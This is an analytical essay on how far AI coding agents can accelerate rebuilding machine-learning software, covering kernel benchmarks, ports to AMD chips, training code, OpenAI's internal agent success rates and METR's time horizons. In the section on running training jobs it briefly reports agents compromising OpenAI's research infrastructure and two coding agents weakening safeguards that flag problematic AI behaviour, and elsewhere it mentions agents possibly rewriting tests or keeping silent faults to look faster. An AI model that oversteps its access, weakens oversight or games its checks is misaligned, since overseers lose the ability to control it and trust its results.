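The agents working alone did worst on the mixture-of-experts layer, the oldest operation in the group, and best on sparse attention, which suggests that unfamiliarity was not the main obstacle. FlashInfer's sparse attention kernels were probably easy to beat because engineers had had little time to tune them. If so, agents could help in a rebuild, where early kernels are likely to be slow too.

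The comparison also exaggerates what the experts contributed. The autonomous search evaluated only 10 to 40 rounds of candidates per operator, and 10 for each Gated DeltaNet kernel. It used an evolutionary search program, whereas the experts worked directly with Codex and Claude Code. Oliaro and colleagues mention that the developers of AKO, one of the harnesses in their benchmark, found during the contest that search programs did far worse than a coding agent left to optimise the kernel itself. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports an agent-generated mixture-of-experts kernel that officially scored 1.71 times FlashInfer's speed, while the best score in the assisted track was 1.68. Baidu's autonomous kernel for the same operator had reached about a quarter of FlashInfer's speed. The results for Baidu's kernel and the 1.71 kernel were averaged differently across test cases, but that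 cannot explain such a large gap.

So agents can handle operations that are a year or so old, with or without an expert directing them. But the contest did not test them on an operation with no existing kernel, such as the invented running memory. FlashInfer supplied a working kernel for every operator, and Baidu instructed the agents to study existing code before writing any.

### Finding a design and carrying it out

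To write a fast kernel, an expert first has to find a good design, such as FlashAttention's use of online softmax, and then turn it into code that keeps the chip busy. A slow kernel could result from a failure at either step. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tried to separate the two, using 26 tasks in which experts had reduced the arithmetic or memory traffic by reorganising the computation. Five models worked on each task twice on B200s, with up to 350 turns each time. In one run, the agent had only the task description, the reference implementation and the usual tools. In the other, it also received a written explanation of the expert's design, covering the mathematical idea, where to keep each piece of data, and how to use the hardware, but not the expert's code.

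In another run, each model wrote a design without any guidance or code, and a different language model graded it out of 100 against the expert's design. The speeds below are relative to the expert kernels and include a penalty for tasks without a correct kernel.

| Model | Grade for its own design | Speed without guidance | Speed with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 73 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
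| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Opus 4.8 went from 59% to 99% of expert speed when it was given the design, so it could evidently implement designs that it had not found, or at least not fully used, on its own. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 received the same explanations and remained far behind, so their main difficulty was implementation. GPT-5.6-Sol's designs earned nearly the same grade as GPT-6-Astra's, but its unguided kernels ran at half the speed, so a good design was not enough to produce a fast kernel.

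The separation is imperfect because the guidance included advice on implementation. When Li and colleagues added the guidance in stages for the three strongest models, the mathematical idea brought the largest gain on average, but advice about the hardware helped further. The guidance raised the cost of model calls for Opus 4.8 from about $24 to $32 per task, not counting GPU time or the work of writing the guidance.

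Without any guidance, GPT-6-Astra wrote kernels that were on average 15% faster than the experts', which is the strongest single result against the familiarity objection. Many of the expert kernels come from public software, so the model may well have seen some of them in training, but reproducing them from memory would only match their speed. Some of the lead may come from specialisation, since the agents could tune their code to a few known input shapes, while the experts' implementations had to handle all shapes. The large effect of guidance on Opus 4.8 is also hard to explain if the model already remembered the designs and could use them.

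### What the reference implementation supplies

The best reason to expect kernel results to carry over to new operations is that the agent still has a reference implementation. It can run the ten lines of PyTorch on any input to get the right answer, and it can check the backward kernel against the gradients PyTorch derives from them. Compiler errors, wrong outputs and profiler readings are as informative for a new operation as for softmax. An agent that starts with poor guesses can therefore still improve, although it may need many more attempts.

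What the reference does not contain is a faster mathematical form of the operation. One of the tasks in D2K-Bench comes from Muon, the update rule that forced DeepSeek to change its training framework for V4. The task starts with a wide matrix of gradients, X, with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns in one test case, and repeats the following five times with different constants a, b and c:

R = X Xᵀ, P = aI + bR + cR², X ← P X

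Code that follows these lines literally multiplies by the wide matrix twice per step, or ten times in all. A little algebra avoids most of that. The next R is (PX)(PX)ᵀ, which equals P R Pᵀ, so a kernel can update the small square matrix R without touching X. It collects the successive P's in another square matrix Q, starting from the identity, and multiplies X by Q only at the end:

R ← P R Pᵀ, Q ← P Q, and finally X ← Q X

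In exact arithmetic, the expert and literal versions give the same answer. On a chip, rounding errors build up in R, so the expert version applies Q after two steps, recomputes R from the new X, and then does the last three steps. It multiplies by the wide matrix four times, compared with ten times in the literal version. It also needs extra multiplications of square matrices, but by a rough count the total arithmetic still falls by about a fifth. Computing only half of each symmetric matrix reduces it further.

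Tuning the literal version would never lead to this one. The agent has to notice the algebra and then judge how much rounding error the model can tolerate. A discovery like this can look like cheating. Kernels from GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 4.8 ran faster than the hardware limit that Li and colleagues had calculated from the reference code, because they did not do all of the reference's arithmetic. A harness that automatically rejected any kernel faster than that limit, one of the defences against cheating described earlier, would have rejected them.

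The reference also cannot tell the agent which inputs to test. Baidu's sparse attention indexer passed the usual check, which compares each kernel with the reference on three random inputs per test case. It sometimes chose the wrong tokens when two scores near the cut-off were almost equal, because its rounding differed slightly from the reference's. When Shui and colleagues later ran one suspicious case 200 times, it failed 3 times. If a kernel fails with probability p on each random input, the chance that n inputs expose the fault is

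1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears on 1.5% of inputs, testing three inputs catches it about 4% of the time, and testing 200 catches it about 95% of the time. In the contest's validation, the indexer failed two of its 128 test cases, and under the rules an operator that fails even one case scores zero. An older version of the kernel passed all 1,206 repeated trials on those two cases. The running memory would need similar repeated tests with table entries near the clipping limit.

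Sometimes the fastest option is to change the operation itself, as in Mamba-2. An agent that has to match the reference cannot do that. It could report that the clip is the obstacle, as the PLENA agent reported a missing instruction, and it could write a fast kernel for the version without the clip. Testing whether the model learns as well without the clip would require a training run.

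## Moving working software to other chips and frameworks

Ports are unusually suitable for agents because the model already works somewhere else, so nobody needs a training run to find out whether its mathematics works. The old version serves as a full specification, including cases nobody thought to write down. An agent can test the port against it by giving both versions the same input, saving the output of every layer, and looking for the first layer where the outputs differ. The old version also sets a target for speed, which a slow reference implementation does not.

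In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that its Claude model had taken about three days to get one of the company's models working on AMD chips, and that this work used to take 6 to 12 months. A ported model has to run, then give the right answers, and then run fast enough to be worth using, and these stages can take very different amounts of work.

### From a first run to a competitive one

Some of the first stage is mechanical, because AMD supplies tools that translate CUDA into HIP by fixed rules. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its recommendation models, which choose the posts and adverts people see, on AMD's MI350X as well as Nvidia's B200. When translated code failed to build, agents read the error messages, applied fixes and recompiled until it succeeded. If a niche CUDA library had no AMD counterpart, agents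 could write a shim, a small substitute that offers the same functions.

Engineers at SemiAnalysis use agents similarly when a lab releases a new open model. For each combination of model, server and chip, an agent fetches the published instructions, sets up the run and investigates any crash. Shan and colleagues found the agents good at tracing errors to the serving software and fixing them with some guidance. They doubt that their team of "2.5 engineers" could have worked at this pace three to six months earlier.

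A model that runs can still give wrong answers. Shan and colleagues describe an AMD set-up for serving DeepSeek-R1 that wrote fluent text but scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a kernel used memory without clearing it first. AMD fixed that in June 2026. In July, a milder fault still lowered the score from about 94% to 80% when the server handled 64 requests at once, but not at any other load they tried. In another case, the model scored above 95% until engineers switched on another way of splitting attention across GPUs, when its score fell to almost zero. An agent that tested each feature separately would have missed this last fault.

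The old version of the software is a reliable test only if the agent can't change it. AMD's kernel agent, GEAK, has a setting that discards the agent's edits to the test files, so the agent cannot pass by rewriting the reference. GEAK's developers also had to fix a harness that sometimes timed the old kernel instead of the agent's new one.

Exactly matching results may be impossible when chips store numbers differently. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes software for the later stages of training that runs on both vendors' chips. Two of its low-precision formats work only on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The older A100 has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic.

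The two common 4-bit formats show how this affects a port. Both store a number as one of a few values, such as 3, 4 or 6, times a scale shared by a block of neighbouring numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 allows fractional scales, but the MXFP4 format that AMD's MI355X supports allows only powers of two. The number 0.9 comes out as follows:

NVFP4: 6 × 0.15625 ≈ 0.94

MXFP4: 4 × 0.25 = 1.00

No other power of two brings MXFP4 closer. The old outputs are still a guide, but someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Meta judged this from complete training runs. Across tens of models trained on both vendors' chips, the training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) differed by at most 0.3%.

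Speed usually takes longer, because good settings for one chip can be bad for another. A GPU splits a large matrix multiplication into tiles and, in the simplest scheme, gives each core one tile at a time. The B200 has 148 cores and the MI350X has 256. Suppose an Nvidia kernel divides its work into 296 tiles. The B200 finishes them in two full rounds. The MI350X also needs two rounds, but in the second only 40 of its cores have anything to do:

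296 / (2 × 256) ≈ 58% of the available core time used

A different tile size fixes this problem, but others require a new algorithm. The MI350X combines eight compute chips, each with its own cache. When thousands of threads add to the same number in memory, those chips have to coordinate every addition. Zhang and colleagues found that kernels with many of these additions can run more than ten times slower on the MI350X than on the B200.

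One such kernel computed attention over sequences of varying length, and its backward pass took twice as long on the MI350X as on the B200. An agent read the profile, recognised the pattern, and rewrote the kernel to sum the gradients in registers and write each total once. The backward pass time fell from 32 to 14 milliseconds, making it 15% to 20% faster than on the B200. The model's overall training throughput rose by 25%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 36% of the training time before the rewrite, so it was an unusually good target.

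Hyperloom, the AMD program that directs GEAK, keeps a new kernel only if the complete serving workload gets faster. Shan and colleagues report that one rewrite on the MI355X raised end-to-end speed by 21.8%, while attempts on another type of matrix multiplication stalled at about 1.1 times the original speed. The speed to beat also changes. AMD (2026) reports on its engineering blog that it took the lead in serving MiniMax-M3 within days of the model's launch, and that Nvidia soon caught up.

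### Anthropic's weekend with AMD's chips

Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) reports an account that Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, gave at an AMD conference on 23 July 2026. Brown said that a single engineer connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude, told it to get the machine working, and left for the weekend. He said that a graph of the performance of Anthropic's leading model kept "going up and up and up over the weekend". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that AMD had offered engineering help and Anthropic had declined it. Shan and colleagues, by contrast, credit Brown himself with the work.

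The November figures come from Anthropic's presentation to investors before its stock market listing. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese news report, identifies the model that did the work as Claude Mythos Preview. The model reached usable performance on the MI355X in about three days and ported or wrote nearly 100% of the kernels with little human intervention. The presentation compared this with 6 to 12 months by conventional methods. This is probably the same work Brown had described as taking a weekend, since the chip and duration match.

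A footnote in the presentation limits the three-day claim to prompt processing for one Anthropic model on the MI355X. The three days did not cover training, the rest of serving, or full performance tuning. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) also describes prompt processing for a single model.

Prompt processing is substantial work, but it is only half of serving. The other half, writing the reply one token at a time, depends more on memory bandwidth and needs different kernels. A company that has ported only prompt processing can still use it by running that step on AMD chips and sending the stored keys and values to other machines, which write the reply. Shan and colleagues estimate that an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1 produces about 290 megabytes to send.

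Taken at face value, the comparison implies a speed-up of roughly 60 to 120 times, but it may compare part of a port with a complete one. Bringing up a new chip platform usually takes dozens of engineers several months, according to Sina. That work would normally include more than getting one model to read prompts.

Anthropic also hasn't published the speed of the ported code, so outsiders cannot compare it with tuned software on either vendor's chips. A steeply rising graph is weak evidence of good final performance, because it may have started very low. For example, fixes to AMD's software made another model, Kimi K2.5, up to 18 times more responsive in less than 30 days, mostly because the model had run so badly before.

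Everyone telling this story had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic was selling shares, and it sells Claude to programmers. The day before Brown's talk, AMD had announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its chips and that AMD would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AMD needs customers to believe that its software is no longer an obstacle.

On the other hand, the order is some evidence that the port worked. Anthropic plans to start deploying the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, which would be reckless if it expected the software to fail. The companies have agreed to spend several years using Claude to optimise workloads for AMD's chips, so they evidently expect substantial work to remain after the first weekend. Even if the port worked, they will have to rewrite some of the kernels for the new chips' instruction set.

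Anthropic's starting point probably helped too. Brown says the company runs on "a diversified range of hardware", so its engineers had presumably already separated much of the model from the code for any one chip. A company whose software had only run on Nvidia GPUs might need longer. Even so, Anthropic had a usable version of a large part of a serving system in three days, with almost no staff time, while AMD once needed multiple quarters to get a fast attention kernel.

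### Hundreds of operators on three kinds of chip

The number of kernels was as much a problem for Meta as the difficulty of writing each one. Meta runs more than 1,500 advert-ranking models on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA accelerators. These models use over 200 preprocessing operators, for tasks such as sorting values into ranges or turning a user's history into table indices. When MTIA lacks one of these operators, Meta may have to do the preprocessing on separate servers. *KernelEvolve* describes a production case in which the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with separate preprocessing servers, compared with at least 61 milliseconds when the client did the preprocessing.

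The KernelEvolve team estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one platform. Applied to all 200 operators, that would be:

200 × 2 to 8 weeks = 400 to 1,600 weeks, or about 8 to 31 engineer-years

The real figure would be lower, because many of the operators are simple and some could share code. But the calculation shows how a port can take years even when no single task does. The work also has to be repeated, because new generations of chips arrive every 12 to 18 months.

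KernelEvolve is Meta's agent system for this work. It searches through versions of a kernel much as other kernel agents do, and draws on a library of notes about each chip. The notes matter most for MTIA, because Meta's private code for it was not in the language models' training data. Good documentation also helped in KernelCraft's tests on unfamiliar chips. Meta tested KernelEvolve with 160 standard PyTorch operators on each of the three platforms, and all 480 versions were correct.

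Meta says the system cut development time from weeks to hours and made code for its production models run up to 17 times faster than PyTorch. The 17-fold speed-up is the best case for individual pieces of code, and PyTorch is often an easy baseline to beat. For an operator that MTIA lacked, a correct kernel of ordinary speed may be more useful than a large speed-up elsewhere, because it lets Meta run the model on the chip.

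The drop from weeks to hours is more relevant to a rebuild. Agents can work on separate operators at the same time, so a company with enough test chips could finish a long list of operators almost as quickly as the hardest one. The weeks-to-hours figure is Meta's estimate for its own system, and it covers only writing kernels, which is one part of a full port.

### What training on AMD needed besides kernels

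Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 account covers far more of the stack. Meta had used AMD chips for inference since 2024, but training was harder. Training requires kernels for the backward pass and synchronizing many GPUs over a network. Before settling on a model, researchers also try too many versions for anyone to tune the software for each run.

Agents did part of the kernel work, using a workflow built on KernelEvolve. Engineers first tuned several important kernels by hand and worked out why they were slow on AMD. They then wrote up the lessons as skills, instructions that tell an agent when a technique applies and how to change the code. Agents applied these techniques to dozens of other kernels and succeeded more than 80% of the time. Meta says development took about a tenth as long.

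Much of the remaining work had little to do with individual model kernels:

- AMD's communication library, which moves data between GPUs, was half as fast as Nvidia's at first. One protocol wrote 128 bytes at a time, which AMD's 64-byte cache lines split in two. A 64-byte replacement doubled the speed of two common operations. With other changes, the library came within 10% to 15% of Nvidia's.
- Meta trains with Shampoo, an update rule that regularly takes the fourth root of large matrices. Engineers had to rewrite part of AMD's linear algebra library to make this fast enough.
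- The MI350X has 288 gigabytes of memory and the B200 has 180. Meta used the difference to process more examples at once, to store intermediate results that it had previously recomputed, and to keep more lookup tables on the GPU.
- Some chips corrupted results without crashing. Meta's software now replays training steps to look for differences, then has the GPUs in a machine vote to identify the faulty one. These checks catch more than twice as many cases as AMD's own tool.
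- AMD's monitoring data was less complete than Nvidia's, so engineers added the measurements Meta already used to manage its Nvidia machines.
- New power controls let the chips exceed their normal limit for tens of milliseconds at a time, which made training 3% to 6% faster.

On one model that ranks posts, all the changes together made training 1.5 times as fast as the direct port. The memory changes contributed a factor of 1.26, which leaves about 1.19 (1.5/1.26) for kernel optimisations. So more of the gain came from changing how Meta trained the model than from rewriting its kernels. An agent asked to reproduce the old version exactly would not look for this kind of improvement.

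Across ten production models, the MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's throughput, with individual results from 82% to 130%. That is a strong result after years of Nvidia-specific tuning, although the comparison slightly favors AMD. Meta capped its B200s at 750 watts to suit its air-cooled servers, while the MI350X had 1,000 watts, which the standard B200 system also allows.

Zhang and colleagues credit agents with repairing builds, writing shims and optimising kernels, but not with the communication library, the linear algebra or the fault detection. They give no overall schedule. Their account therefore supports the claim that agents save a lot of time on one part of a training port, but it doesn't show that a whole port now takes days.

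### Between frameworks and languages

A port can also keep the chip and change the software, commonly by moving a model from PyTorch to JAX, a framework from Google. The invented running memory takes ten lines in either framework, but the code updates the table S differently. In PyTorch, a loop can overwrite S at each token. JAX arrays cannot change once created, so the programmer writes a function that takes the old table and one token and returns a new table and an output. JAX then applies that function to each token in turn.

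An agent can make this change easily and check it against the PyTorch version. The harder errors come from conventions that aren't explicit in either program. PyTorch stores a linear layer's weights with the output dimension first, while Flax, a popular library for JAX, puts the input dimension first. If an agent forgets to transpose the weights, a non-square matrix causes an error immediately, but a square one loads normally and gives wrong answers.

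Default settings cause subtler differences. GELU, a common activation function, is exact by default in PyTorch and approximate in JAX. The two differ by less than 0.0005, so a test of one layer with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass. The difference might still show up after dozens of layers. Comparing every layer at a tight tolerance finds it quickly, and changing one option removes it.

An agent rewrote most of the model architectures in Hugging Face's library when Oliaro and colleagues built their benchmark, which is good evidence that agents can do this on a large scale. That work stayed within PyTorch and tested outputs but not speed, but it is close to the first two stages of a framework port.

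The same method can work for larger programs if their tests do not depend on the language the program is written in. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, has moved from Zig to Rust, both languages for fast low-level software. Its tests are largely JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so engineers can run them on either version and compare the results. Much of a machine-learning framework has the same structure, with Python tests calling a core written in C++. A replacement core could pass all those tests and still be slower, or fail under loads not covered by the tests.

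### Agents in place of compilers

Like a compiler, an agent that ports kernels translates code from one form to another. But a compiler applies rules that its designers expect to hold for every program, while an agent rewrites one program and then tests the result. The agent can therefore try changes that general rules would not allow, such as replacing thousands of shared additions with a sum in registers, but its code is only as trustworthy as the tests.

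Agents are also far too slow for some of what compilers do. Meta's recommendation models contain thousands of different matrix shapes, each of which may need its own tile size. If an agent spent an hour on each of 3,000 shapes, it would use 3,000 GPU-hours, and the next version of the model might have new ones. Engineers at AMD and Meta instead use Origami, a program that predicts the best tile size from a formula. In simplified form:

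time = ⌈tiles / cores⌉ × (first load + steps × max(arithmetic, memory) + final store)

The brackets around the fraction mean rounding up, which accounts for the half-empty second round in the 296-tile example. Each step takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its memory traffic. Origami compares all the options in microseconds, and its choices reach 93% of the speed of the best ones found by exhaustive testing. Engineers can adapt it to another chip mostly by changing a few constants, such as cache sizes and bandwidths. An agent could save more time by helping to write a tool like this than by tuning every shape itself.

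Agents and compilers mostly work together. KernelEvolve's agents often write in Triton, deciding which operations to fuse and how to divide the work, and a compiler turns the result into machine code for Nvidia, AMD or MTIA. Zhang and colleagues argue that the same skills could extend to any accelerator with a similar language and compiler, including Google's and Amazon's. They have already adapted a method for handling contended additions from AMD's GPUs to MTIA, where it made some kernels about ten times faster. Starting with a chip that has no working compiler would be much harder.

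Agents have also begun to write lower layers of the software stack. Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president of AI software, used Claude Code to build a GPU driver in Python that bypasses AMD's usual software. According to *AMD VP Used Claude Code to Build a Pure-Python GPU Driver* (2026), the driver had passed 130 tests by 4 March 2026. Elangovan uses it for stress tests and debugging. That is far from running a commercial service on it, but the driver suggests that a missing layer need not stop a project for long.

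### When there is no fast version to match

Some of these advantages also apply to a new architecture, because an agent can still fix crashes and check outputs against the reference implementation. Agents should be able to translate code, write shims and register operations with a framework about as quickly. The Anthropic and Meta results are good evidence that this part of a rebuild can shrink from months to days or weeks.

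The reference does not provide a fast design or a realistic target speed. Someone porting attention to AMD can see how FlashAttention divides its work and how fast it runs on Nvidia. For the first kernel for the running memory, the only guide is the roofline, a theoretical speed limit that production kernels often fall far short of. If the new kernel reaches 30% of the roofline, it is hard to tell whether it is already close to the best practical speed or should be twice as fast.

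A new architecture has no previous training run to compare against, which may be a bigger problem. When Meta trained a model on AMD chips, it could compare the loss with that of the same model on Nvidia chips. If the running memory trains badly at large scale, the cause might be a faulty kernel, a rare rounding problem or a weak architecture. The team can train a small model with the slow reference and check that the fast version follows the same loss curve, but some faults appear only with longer texts or thousands of chips, where the reference is too slow to run.

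These problems are worst for the first fast version. Once the running memory trains well on one vendor's chips, that version provides the missing design, target speed and loss curve for ports to other chips. A lab that wants its architecture on three vendors' chips therefore has one difficult build and two ports to do, and the evidence for large time savings is much stronger for the ports.

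## Training code, data pipelines and the running of training jobs

An agent can check a new kernel against its reference in seconds. The code that runs whole training jobs takes longer to test, because some faults appear only when many chips work together, and others show up only as a slightly worse model after days of computing. Agents already do parts of this work well, such as monitoring runs and tracing crashes, but they are much less reliable at writing code for a large system without help.

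### One step of a training run

Suppose a lab trains the invented running-memory model on 10,000 chips, with 100 copies of the model that each occupy 100 chips. Each training step goes like this:

1. The data pipeline gives every copy different text.
2. Each copy runs forward through its layers. Chips that hold different layers, or different pieces of one matrix, send each other their intermediate results.
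3. Each copy compares its predictions with the actual next tokens and runs backward to obtain gradients.
4. The copies exchange their gradients and average them.
5. The chips update the weights, and the next step begins.

A new architecture mostly changes the second and third steps, while a new update rule such as Muon changes the fifth. The chips wait for one another throughout, so one slow chip delays the rest, and a chip failure usually stops the run.

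To limit the damage, the code regularly saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights, the update rule's running averages and the position in the data. After a failure it swaps out the faulty machine, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. If each chip fails once in five years, a run on 10,000 chips suffers a failure about every 4.4 hours. Let C be the time a checkpoint holds up training, T the time between checkpoints and M the time between failures. The share of time lost is roughly:

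C/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving checkpoints, and the second is the time spent repeating work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when T = √(2CM). If saving takes one minute, the best interval is about 23 minutes, and the run loses about 9% of its time, not counting restarts. With hourly checkpoints, it would lose about 13%.

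An agent can test recovery code by deliberately killing a small job and checking that it resumes correctly. Many other faults in training code never stop the job.

### Faults that let the run continue

When training code splits a text of 100,000 tokens over four chips, each chip after the first should start with the memory table that the previous chip produced. If the code instead starts every chip with an empty table, the run does not crash, and it gets faster because no chip has to wait for another. An agent trying to speed up training might keep this change.

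The loss barely moves either. If the fading factor g is 0.999, an entry in the table shrinks to about a third of its size after 1,000 tokens, so the missing history mainly affects the first thousand or so tokens on three of the chips. If their loss rises by 0.1, the average over the whole text rises by:

3 × 1,000 × 0.1 / 100,000 = 0.003

That is 0.15% of a loss of about 2. The training losses of Meta's models on AMD and Nvidia chips differed by up to 0.3%, so a comparison with that tolerance would miss the fault. The finished model would be worse at using earlier parts of a long text, which the running memory was supposed to make possible with little computation.

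A mistake in averaging gradients can be hard to notice. Suppose one chip has 1,000 tokens to learn from and another has only 100. If each chip averages its own gradients and the code then averages the two results, each token on the second chip counts ten times as much as each token on the first. The model still learns, but it gives too much weight to short documents.

Bugs like these get into mature software too. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool that detects silent bugs in distributed training. The tool detected all 11 known bugs that its developers took from the public issue pages of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two Nvidia training libraries. The developers then tested the latest stable releases with many combinations of ways to split a model and found three more bugs, which Nvidia confirmed. In some of the bugs, an operation received an outdated input or one with the wrong scale or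 layout. The three new bugs are stronger evidence that the tool works than the known ones, and they show that Nvidia's testing had missed faults in code that many labs use.

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) lists failures particular to these systems, including errors in allocation, communication, concurrency, and arrays spread over several chips. A test on one GPU can't reproduce most of them.

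The usual defence, which resembles a kernel test, is to run a small model on one chip, run the same weights and text split over eight, and compare the intermediate results and gradients layer by layer. With the empty-table fault, the outputs would differ starting at the first token on the second chip, long before the fault showed in the average loss. Agents can write and run such tests quickly. But a small test can't show what happens when a message between chips arrives late once in a million steps, or when rounding errors build up over weeks.

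### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from the company's own researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

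A September OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company judged success. An AI agent classified each task as a success or failure and estimated how long a person would have needed. Tasks with uncertain outcomes were left out. OpenAI updated the method for November, so some details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly distort the reported success rate. If the classifier could judge 70 of 100 tasks and counted 35 as successes, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The classifier would probably also record a success when an agent's training code has a silent bug but runs and is accepted by the researcher, even if the bug is discovered a month later.

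The figures are strict in one respect, because a task doesn't count as unaided if a person stepped in even once. In the September data, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Many of the tasks that agents failed to finish alone may therefore have needed only a correction or two.

The improvement since March is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures overstate the models' progress if researchers have learned which tasks suit agents, and understate it if they now delegate harder tasks within each time band.

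Agents may succeed more often at monitoring than at serving (79% against 25%) partly because monitoring doesn't require them to produce working code. A monitoring agent reads the loss, the size of the gradients and the error messages from the chips, and reports anything unusual. Healthy runs may also inflate the success rate. If nothing is wrong in 70% of cases, an agent that always reports a healthy run would be right 70% of the time, so an agent could score 79% and still be poor at spotting rare faults.

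Serving code is difficult because it has to handle requests of every length, work with a server's existing features, and run fast. Oliaro and colleagues met the same difficulty when they put agents' kernels into complete models, and only 20% of the trials ran correctly at first. Distributed training code is probably more like serving code than monitoring code because it also has to fit into a large existing system, although its input shapes are usually fixed.

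The difference has a large effect on how much time an engineer saves. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person starts again from scratch if the attempt fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected human time is:

0.5 + 3 × (1 − p) hours

This comes to about 1.1 hours at 79%, a saving of 62%, and 2.75 hours at 25%, a saving of 8%. The 8% estimate is too low if a failed attempt leaves useful code or needs only a hint, as apparently happens with many of OpenAI's tasks.

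OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. In October they ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and interviewees still complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

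The evidence on troubleshooting is more concrete. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. In its September report, OpenAI said that attendance had fallen during 2026 and that one team had stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels had also fallen, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. Troubleshooting help from agents could prevent many short delays during a rebuild, when much of the software is new and breaks often.

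Agents that run training jobs also need access to the machines, which creates a security risk. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training containers after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. While it tightened security, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. A pause of that length would noticeably delay a rebuild planned to take a few months. In October, according to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

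### METR's tests of longer tasks

OpenAI's success rates depend on what its researchers choose to delegate. METR avoids this problem by choosing the tasks itself and testing public models on them. Its latest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to do it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. One way of writing the curve is:

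P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, the newest public models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check. The models did worse on tasks METR added that call for judgement. In one, they had to design an AI evaluation that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, but rated Claude Opus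 5.5's work "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A rebuild includes work that an agent can check automatically, such as making eight chips give the same gradients as one. It also includes work that takes judgement, such as deciding whether a strange bump in the loss curve comes from the code, the data or the architecture. A wrong guess about the bump can waste days of computing.

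METR's working week seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report that agents fail more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. Treating OpenAI's two October bands as tasks of three and six hours, and fitting METR's curve to them, gives:

β ≈ 0.66, h ≈ 2.4 hours

A 50% horizon of one working week, or 40 hours, would be about 17 times as long. The same curve gives an 80% success rate only for tasks of about 17 minutes, close to the adjusted figure of 16 minutes that the writer Ramez Naam calculated from OpenAI's data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as these real tasks at 80% success. For Google's internal data, the ratio is 41.

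Naam concludes that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and badly overstate what agents can do in messy real work. He is probably right about the direction, but the ratio is a poor guide to the size of the overstatement. OpenAI counts any human intervention against the agent, and its researchers may assign tasks that depend on facts the agent cannot know. Some tasks may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of them were, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon would fall to zero however good the model was.

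For a rebuild, the right figure probably lies between the two. The lab can make the work more like METR's tasks by writing precise specifications and tests, but connecting new code to an old training system with undocumented behavior is more like the work at OpenAI.

METR's measurements are also getting less precise as models improve. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the tests contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. Cotra cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the human times are still estimates. Timing three experts for a week each on one task would cost $18,000 at the $150 an hour METR has assumed elsewhere.

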